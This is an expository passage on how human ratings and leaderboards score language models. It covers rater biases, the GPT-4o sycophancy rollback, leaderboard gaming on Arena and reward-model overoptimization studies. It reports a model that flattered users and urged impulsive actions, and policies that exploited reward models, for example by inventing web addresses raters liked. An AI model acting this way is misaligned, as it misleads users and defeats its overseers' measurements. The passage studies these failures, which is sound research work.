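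Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 of these responses, written by 21 models and rated by 1,396 people. They compared responses to the same request and adjusted for which model wrote each one. Length had the strongest association with ratings, at about 5.6 more points per standard deviation. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points per standard deviation, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. The participants had earlier rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, but the survey did not include length.

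This need not be a bias, since the median response was only 57 words long and a longer one may well have been more complete. Participants also saw longer responses as more factual and informative. They may have been right, since a longer response has room for more facts, but the study did not check whether the facts were correct.

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two responses a given person would prefer. Information about that person improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's preferences improved it by 1.11. They cite a similar result from *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that training a model on one person's preferences was only marginally better than training it on everyone's. People's tastes did differ. Participants varied consistently in how much they rewarded length,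 and those who asked for shorter answers rewarded it less. But with a median of six conversations per person, Chen and colleagues could not estimate these differences well enough to improve their predictions much. For a policy trained on pooled ratings, though, the average taste is what matters, and on average longer responses scored higher.

French voters have some of the same preferences. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where the public compares two anonymous models. It adjusts for the model and for other features of the text. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in variety of vocabulary with 17% higher odds. Longer answers also won more often. Lists, which PRISM's participants liked, made no clear difference. *The Reader is the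 Metric* (2025), a study of stories by people and by AI, also found a preference for varied vocabulary in a cluster of readers who were mostly not experts.

Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell whether presentation had swayed the voters or whether better answers also tended to be better presented. They did not find that adjusting the rankings for presentation made them a better measure of models' abilities.

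Experiments that change the length of outputs are more informative than correlations. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated outputs at different levels of quality, and the better ones tended to be longer. They then rewrote the worse output in 300 pairs to reverse which of the two was longer, and asked returning annotators to choose again. They estimate that about 66% of the annotators' original above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length. For example, if annotators had picked the better output 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance would be associated with length. The researchers warn that this is not necessarily a bias, because length and quality may be hard to separate.

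*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) had raters either read or listen to the same responses, whereas *JudgmentBench* changed the text as well as its length. Listeners were less sensitive to length than readers. So some of the appeal of a long response seems to depend on seeing it on a page, and listeners in a test might give a policy less credit for padding.

These recent studies offer less evidence about confidence. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Hosking and others (2024), which found that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are. InstructGPT's labelers, who were told to reward humility, seem to have preferred less assertive responses. Instructions may therefore be able to reverse a common preference, and if so, new labelers given the same instructions would acquire the reversed preference too.

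### Where groups of raters disagree

Other tastes vary from one group to another, so changing the raters can make a difference. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features people reward in a dataset without a researcher suggesting them first. They found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while the annotators behind PRISM and another preference dataset, HH-RLHF, dislike them. A policy that learned to joke from Reddit votes would probably get lower ratings from those annotators.

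Experts and laypeople can disagree about which writing is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages that trained writers and AI models wrote in the style of well-known authors. The judges were 28 experts from graduate writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers, none of whom knew who had written each passage. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. The published odds ratios imply that the experts chose the AI passage for quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. A new sample of general readers would probably also have preferred the AI's writing, just as a separate group of labelers also preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's.

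The experts were not neutral either, since they came from the same group that had written the human passages. Nobody judged their own work, but they may still have rewarded the style their programs teach. But they agreed with each other moderately well about quality (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08).

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each author it was to imitate. After this training, the experts chose its passages for quality 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%. The training used books, not either group's ratings, so the improvement could not have come from learning to please these readers. Both groups liked the new passages more, which is more convincing than if only one group had.

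Disagreement can also come from how raters understand the question. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judged replies to someone describing a personal difficulty. In 48% of the conversations where experts found the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. If crowdworkers supplied both the training and test ratings, a model could learn to write replies that experts find dismissive and still score well on empathy.

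*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much a win rate changes when the raters change. Jha used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. He focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. Jha treats this figure as a minimum because these pairs were probably easier to judge than most. In MT-Bench, another set of comparisons, its creators and outside experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of similar cases.

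Most of these disagreements canceled out in the totals. Both groups ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order, and switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Jha calculates that shifts of this size would still change the order of at least two models 86% of the time in a ranking of ten, and almost always in a ranking of twenty, because the models' win rates would be closer together.

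A shift of two or three points would hardly matter to InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3, but it could decide whether a new version of a model appears better than the last. Jha's figures also come from models that had not been trained on either group's choices in this dataset. A policy trained on the crowdworkers' choices could learn to produce what crowdworkers like and experts don't, which might widen the gap between the two groups' verdicts.

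## User votes as training data and as the score

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, partly on user ratings. It then used user ratings to help decide whether to release the update. The ratings were good, but OpenAI withdrew the update within a week.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on this feedback. The update also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them to please them).

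Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of questions covering math, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also had a small number of users try the model in an A/B test. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the model.

The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some felt its behavior was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

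The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B test was independent of the training signal in one respect, because it used new conversations and so ratings that were high by chance in the training data could not carry over. But the test ratings came from the same public, who pressed the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons just after reading a response. If users liked responses that agreed with them, this could have raised both the reward in training and the test result.

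The other two measures in the A/B test, side-by-side choices and usage, gave only a little more protection. A side-by-side choice also records what a person likes at that moment. Usage measures behavior rather than opinion, but people may well spend more time with an assistant that flatters them.

OpenAI published no figures from the test and did not report how heavily it weighted the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its explanation also involves several changes at once, so the case is weak evidence that the ratings alone made the model sycophantic, but better evidence that user approval can fail to reveal sycophancy.

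Users complained once the update was public, and OpenAI thanked them for speaking up. They came from the same public as the people in the A/B test, but they were describing the model's behavior in their own words instead of rating single responses. Far more people were also using the model by then. The public could therefore recognize the problem, and asking people in the test a different question might have revealed it sooner.

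OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better thing to ask users about, but if their answers were used for both training and testing, the test would still overlap with the training.

### How votes become a leaderboard score

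Users of public leaderboards can supply both training data and scores for many companies at once. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, receives responses from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

A plain win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that turns labelers' choices into a reward model's scores. Here each language model gets one score, where a reward model gives one to each response. On the usual Elo scale, ignoring ties, the formula is

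P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. Two models that were never paired can be compared through their results against common opponents.

Voters have an advantage over InstructGPT's labelers, since they wrote the requests and know what they wanted. They also bring new requests every day, which makes it harder for a company to train on the test questions. But companies can learn from the votes and conversations on the site, and the same public then scores the models those companies release.

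Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of those models less often than its proprietary rivals. They report, among other problems, that a company can raise its score by testing many variants and publishing only the best, or by training on data from the site.

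### Publishing the best of many variants

Companies can test unreleased models on the site under code names. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, which is imprecise. The site published a score only if the company released the model.

The operators said this policy prevented companies from reporting their highest test score. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, was disappointed by the answer. A company could still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and never disclose the others.

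Picking the best of n variants raises the score partly through luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 once and 1069 the other time, with four other models in between. Arena's operators correctly replied that this difference was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each score. If those are the usual 95% intervals, two copies of one model would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the error.

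The two sides also disagreed about how large the benefit could be. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The operators estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation in which all submissions were identical.

These figures measure different things. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should come out about 14 points too high, which is close to the operators' figure. This gain is luck, and it fades as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose true win rates differed. If the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, one would expect a gain of 50 points from 20 variants. Nobody outside the companies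 knows how widely real variants differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different variants of another Cohere model, they scored 1059 and 1097.

New votes do not remove a gain that comes from real differences in appeal. The operators see nothing wrong with such a gain, because they think a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the variant voters like best is also the most helpful. But if voters like it partly for reasons unrelated to helpfulness, new votes from the same public will favor it for those reasons too.

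### Training on data from the arena

Companies can use data from the site to improve their models as well as to choose among finished ones. An earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered early access to data for companies "who wish to improve their models" and let a company receive up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model. Regardless of the policy, companies that run their models on their own servers see every request the site sends them.

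Some companies receive much more of this data than others. Singh and colleagues used the number of comparisons each company's models took part in to estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models received another 8.9%. The operators countered that open models made up 40.9% of the total, which is close to the researchers' own combined figure of 38.6% for the two kinds of open model.

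To measure how much arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same setup, except that arena examples made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. The rest came from a general collection covering math, code, instruction following and several languages. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

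| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains in the arena did not carry over to general ability.

Arena replied that the experiment used only a model judge, with no human votes, and therefore could not support claims about Chatbot Arena scores. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. But that correlation describes how well Arena-Hard ranks existing models, and it might not hold for models trained on arena data.

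The models may have learned what arena users like, or they may have learned to handle the kinds of request that arena users make. The second would be a real improvement for those users, but MMLU would probably not detect it, because a multiple-choice test measures little of what makes a conversation useful. The experiment is good evidence that arena data can greatly raise scores on arena-like tests, but it does not establish how much of the rise comes from learning what users like.

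Contamination may also explain part of the advantage. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests their models received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

### Llama 4 and the new rules

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but it was not the model that people could download.

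LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the experimental model's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

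Meta denied training on test sets. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, despite its title, notes that the site did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model as experimental. Meta did not disclose how it had customized the model, so the case can't be attributed to a single mechanism. The 27 private variants suggest that Meta selected among versions, and the style of the responses suggests training aimed at voters, with or without the site's data.

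The fall from 2nd to 32nd may be smaller than it looks, since The Decoder cautions that the scores of neighboring models often differ very little. The two ranks also belong to different models. They are evidence that Meta's changes made the experimental version more appealing to voters, but not that the extra appeal came without real improvement. Testing that would have required comparing the two versions on something other than votes.

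The operators have since changed their rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, from September 2025, marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also required companies that want a score listed before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

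| How a company can raise its score | Do fresh votes remove the gain? | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one model and releasing another | Yes, if people vote on the released model | Arena removes the model until it can test it again |
| Keeping the luckiest of several variants | Yes | The score stays preliminary until fresh votes come in |
| Keeping the variant that voters like best | No | Arena allows it |
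| Training on arena conversations | No | Arena shares them to help companies improve their models |

The rules address luck and swapped models, but they still allow the two practices that could make the evaluation circular. Arena regards both practices as part of its service to companies.

### Correcting for length and style

The operators' main defense against voters' tastes is a statistical correction. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the leaderboard at the time, introduced it as "style control". It covers the length of a response and the number of headings, bold passages and list items. The idea is to add these features to the Bradley-Terry formula:

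log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + c × (style of A − style of B)

The fit uses all the votes to estimate the models' scores and a coefficient c for each feature. These scores are in log-odds instead of Elo points. The corrected ranking uses only the scores, as if the two responses had the same style.

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and that A's responses are longer. If a length difference of this size usually adds 0.25 to the log-odds, subtracting it leaves 0.16, so A should beat B only 54% of the time when their responses are equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to a benchmark judged by a model, and the correction raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

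In Arena's analysis, the correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, below most of the leading ones and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B substantially. The experimental Llama 4 model fell only from second place to fifth, so either it had real strengths or it appealed to voters in ways the correction did not cover.

Style control can remove too much. Because votes alone can't separate length from quality, the correction may penalize a model for being thorough.

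It can also remove too little, because it covers only the features that someone thought to count. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone to those features. The analysis is observational, and the operators acknowledge that a positive tone may go together with better answers. Factual errors are harder to correct for. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers containing factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking about several qualities separately improved language models' ratings, particularly on accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

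Adjusting scores for length and bold text does not correct for sycophancy like that of GPT-4o, because a response can agree with a bad plan in two plain sentences. Companies that train on votes may also drift toward whichever appealing features the adjustment leaves out, since those features still raise scores.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena is still widely used. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that it added new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in September and October 2026, often several in a week. Arena now shows each model's rank with the range of ranks that the margins of error allow, which makes small leads harder to exaggerate.

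Since May 2026, the rankings have included votes from ordinary one-model chats that Arena converts into comparisons partway through. The operators found two new biases in these votes. Voters favored the response on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena corrects for both the same way it corrects for style. The second bias suggests that people's preferences depend partly on what they have just read.

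*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from the findings of Singh and colleagues that leaderboards based on user votes seem to measure how persuasive responses are to typical users, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. The claim about persuasion goes further than the evidence, because none of the experiments separated persuasion from help. The claim about long tasks is stronger, since users vote on a response before anyone has acted on it.

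Arena itself has moved beyond votes. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that counts events such as file downloads, repeated attempts and signs of disapproval. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, in July it added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, and in October an index of unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. A model can't do well on these measures just by writing responses that people enjoy, but some of the signals come from user behavior and model judges, which have their own biases.

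Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models with reward models, which predict votes and are based on millions of its users' preferences. A company that has trained on Arena data could then benefit twice from matching those preferences, first in the users' votes and again in the reward models' scores.

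## Scoring a model with the reward model that trained it

While a policy trains, its average reward-model score rises because the training algorithm changes the policy in whatever way raises that score. This would happen even if the score measured something unrelated to helpfulness, such as the number of commas. A rising score therefore shows that the optimization works, and a flat one may point to a bug. To draw conclusions about helpfulness, the developer has to know that the score still tracks it for the kind of response the policy now writes.

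Testing on new requests does not establish this, since habits that the reward model scores highly carry over to them. The reward model is also less accurate on the kind of response that training produces. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early Anthropic assistant, better responses were harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for responses from the first models, 70% for responses that an earlier reward model had helped to select, and 67% for responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

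### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Finding the point where a rising score stops being meaningful requires comparing it with people's judgments throughout training, which takes a great many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoids this by using a reward model in place of people. It calls the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT the "gold" model and treats its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score is the training score, and the gold model's score is the reference score.

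They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model. Bai and colleagues explain why the square root is convenient. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to it, so the training score rises in roughly a straight line against d. In best-of-n sampling, d depends only on the number of draws:

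d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The reference score did not follow a straight line. Measured from zero at the starting model, it followed these curves:

best-of-n: reference score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: reference score = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the early rise, and β controls the loss that builds up as d grows. Both depend on the method and on the reward model.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reference score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 draws. This example also assumes that the training score rises by an invented 1.2 for each unit of d.

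| Responses drawn | d | Training score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.79 | 1.16 |

Drawing sixteen responses gives about four fifths of the possible gain. Increasing the number of draws from 1,400 to 60,000 makes the chosen responses slightly worse by the reference score but raises the training score by another quarter. A developer who saw only the training score could not tell that the responses had started getting worse.

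At the peak, the training score overstates the gain by 1.75. The training score's slope exceeds α by 0.2 per unit of d, which accounts for 0.5 of this. The researchers' interpretation of their curves suggests that this part is the ordinary error from selecting on an imperfect measure. The other 1.25 comes from the β term, which they attribute mostly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

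With reinforcement learning, the reference score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.8, at d = 4.5. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n does for a similar gain, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods. The relation between training score and reference score was similar for both, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

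The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it still predicted the reference score well when they extended the experiment to 60,000. They never found a satisfactory formula for the training score, so the straight line in the table is a simplification.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimization before the reference score fell. β changed smoothly enough with size for the researchers to predict the height of the peak. In the worked case, halving β to 0.1 would double the peak to 2.5. Best-of-n would then need about 200 billion draws to reach the peak, so in practice the developer would never see a decline.

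More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the reference score substantially, but training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise it. The researchers could not find a simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

A theory paper from September 2026 proposes one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting model may not exceed K. They assume that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all responses is relevant to any one request. The gain then cannot exceed

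σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The formula combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within K of the starting model can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a particular request, and contain no information about the rest. Even a perfect choice among N normally distributed responses is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations better than average.

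For example, if σ = 1 and p = 1%, the data limit is 3.9 with 100,000 comparisons, and a K above 7.6 cannot raise it. With 10 million comparisons, a hundred times as many, the limit is 4.9, about a quarter higher.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the number of draws that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when they added noise to the labels. The results are strong evidence that returns diminish very quickly but weaker evidence for the exact square root, though the larger reward models favored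 it.

A developer should adjust the KL budget as the number of comparisons grows, because the useful budget grows with the logarithm of that number. The theory gives an upper limit but does not locate the peak for a particular reward model. Aouad and colleagues found their peaks using the gold score, which a developer with only a training score does not have. They selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged model and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

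*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also reports two less intuitive results from comparing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less, since it started from a higher level, but its reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between training and reference scores was also nearly the same for both policies. The larger policy was therefore no better at exploiting the reward model, at least at these two sizes.

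At a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the KL penalty had higher training scores than those trained without it, but their reference scores were no higher. The penalty's effect on the reference score was like that of stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a developer still needs another measurement to decide how strong to make the penalty.

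### Training without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons to adjust the policy directly, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. This leaves no separate model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall.

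"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" studies policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained to summarize Reddit posts. The policies were trained with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a policy close to its starting model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones, and the win rates were used in place of a gold score. When the constraint was loose, most policies peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The largest policy was less prone to this than the smallest, and policies trained with IPO were less prone to it than those trained with the other methods.

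The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the evidence for a hump is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula for it.

Rafailov and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong, with three possible responses and two comparisons. In one comparison a rater preferred the first response to the second, and in the other a rater preferred the second to the first. The policy satisfies the training objective if it makes these two responses equally likely. It can do this by giving each a probability of one half, or by making both extremely unlikely and almost always writing the third response, which nobody has rated. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so a policy trained on them has a great deal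 of freedom to favor unrated ones.

A DPO policy also has an equivalent of the training score, which is how often training raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. This figure had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

### The gold score is also a model's score

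In the experiments with a gold model, nobody asked people whether the responses had improved, and one published example shows why this matters. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the smaller reward model selected "A sponge" from ten draws, and the gold model scored it 0.48. From 30,000 draws, the smaller model selected a response about potholes letting water in and damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

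One riddle is weak evidence about averages, but it shows that a rise in the gold score could be an error. The researchers say the main limitation of their work is that the gold model's labels may not match what people want.

The gold model took the place of human labelers by making the choices that the smaller models learned to predict. Its score could fall while theirs rose. By analogy, a developer who has the original labelers grade the finished policy can catch errors that the reward model made in imitating them, such as giving high scores to answers far longer than any the labelers had seen. But preferences that the labelers themselves hold, such as the one for hedged answers that Ouyang and colleagues suspected among InstructGPT's labelers, would raise both the labelers' scores and the reward model's.

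The smaller reward models also had the same architecture as the gold model and learned from labels without noise. Real labelers are inconsistent and have little in common with a language model, so the actual peak could come earlier or later than in these curves.

### Splitting the preference data in half

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimization using human data. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained one reward model on each. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored it with the second, which played no part in the policy's training. If the policy was only exploiting accidents in the first half of the data, the second model's score should stop rising while the first's continues to rise.

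The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other one did. Bai and colleagues ran the test with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and concluded that larger reward models were more robust. Small policies trained against equally small reward models eventually scored poorly when a 52-billion-parameter model was used to evaluate them.

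The split needs no new labels, but Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way. In their own data, crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of workers, so a policy that invented web addresses could raise both scores. Dividing the data also leaves each reward model with half as many comparisons, which probably makes it easier to exploit than one trained on all of them.

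Bai and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers talk simultaneously to two versions of the model from different stages of training and choose the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores. A one-point lead in reward-model score should correspond to a lead of 174 Elo points.

The crowdworkers preferred the later versions, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Some of this gap came from a difference in the conversations, not from exploitation of the reward model. The predictions were based on single responses added to conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the tested models throughout. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. Adding up score differences across many versions may also exaggerate the total.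 If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, A's real lead over C is probably less than four.

The rest of the discrepancy came from differences between people's judgments and the reward model's scores for the same responses. This is the part that exploitation best explains. Crowdworkers did find an improvement, but the reward model's scores overstated it.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

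Bai and colleagues' two reward models also started from language models trained on the same general text. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that this limited how much the reward models could differ, so the split may have understated the problem.

To test the effect of a shared starting point, the researchers trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial state and the sample of text it sees. The researchers then built five reward models from each language model, again varying only the seed. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses. But when one reward model picked the best of n responses, reward models built from a different language model scored that response significantly lower than those built from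 the same one. Two reward models built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, both for summaries and for assistant responses.

These reward models were trained on the same human comparisons, so the labels cannot explain their disagreement. The disagreement persisted in larger models and grew when the reward models scored the policy's responses after reinforcement learning. A second reward model is therefore a stricter check if it has a different starting model as well as different training data.

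A developer can also train against several reward models at once, since they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models into an ensemble and used the mean of their scores, the median, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. If only one model overrates a response, the combined score is lower than that model's own. Reward models have arbitrary zero points, so the researchers first had to add a training term that kept scores near zero to make the median meaningful.

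Ensembles of reward models gave better results than single ones, and ensembles whose members started from different models did best. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Its errors might resemble the ensemble's, so they also used a model judge that had not seen the preference data.

The ensembles still failed where all the members made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. The members' scores agreed on these outputs, so neither the median nor the penalty for disagreement helped.

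Suppose the developer in the earlier illustration, who keeps the best of 16 responses, replaces the single rater with the average of five. Half of each rater's bias is common to all five, and the rest of the bias and the noise are independent. The real gain in helpfulness rises from 1.25 to 1.49. But the part of the score that comes from the common bias also rises, from 0.31 to 0.37, because selection acts more strongly on what remains when there is less noise. An ensemble is thus a good way to improve training, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that the policy improved. Panels of model judges have the same weakness.

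### Llama 2's second reward model

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used a second reward model to check its Llama 2 chat models. Meta trained the chat models in five rounds of preference training, collecting new comparisons each week and updating its reward models. Within each round, it first compared candidates by their scores from the latest reward models. It later had people evaluate the major versions.

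Citing Goodhart's law, Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. It had not yet seen the two kinds of score diverge, and suggested that the repeated updates might be why. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives this suggestion some theoretical support. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the paper's formula for reinforcement learning predicts a reference score β × d × log k higher than if the developer had used a single stage. This assumes that α and β stay the same throughout and that distances add up. Using more stages also does not reduce the ordinary loss from selecting on an imperfect measure.

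The general reward model was a less independent check than it sounds. Half the training data for Meta's own helpfulness reward model came from Meta's helpfulness comparisons, and the other half was a mixture of Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. If the general reward model was trained on some of the same public data, it could have acquired some of the same errors. The score also rose despite at least one loss of ability. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, which Meta's researchers noticed by reading its output. They corrected this by bringing back the best responses from all earlier rounds.

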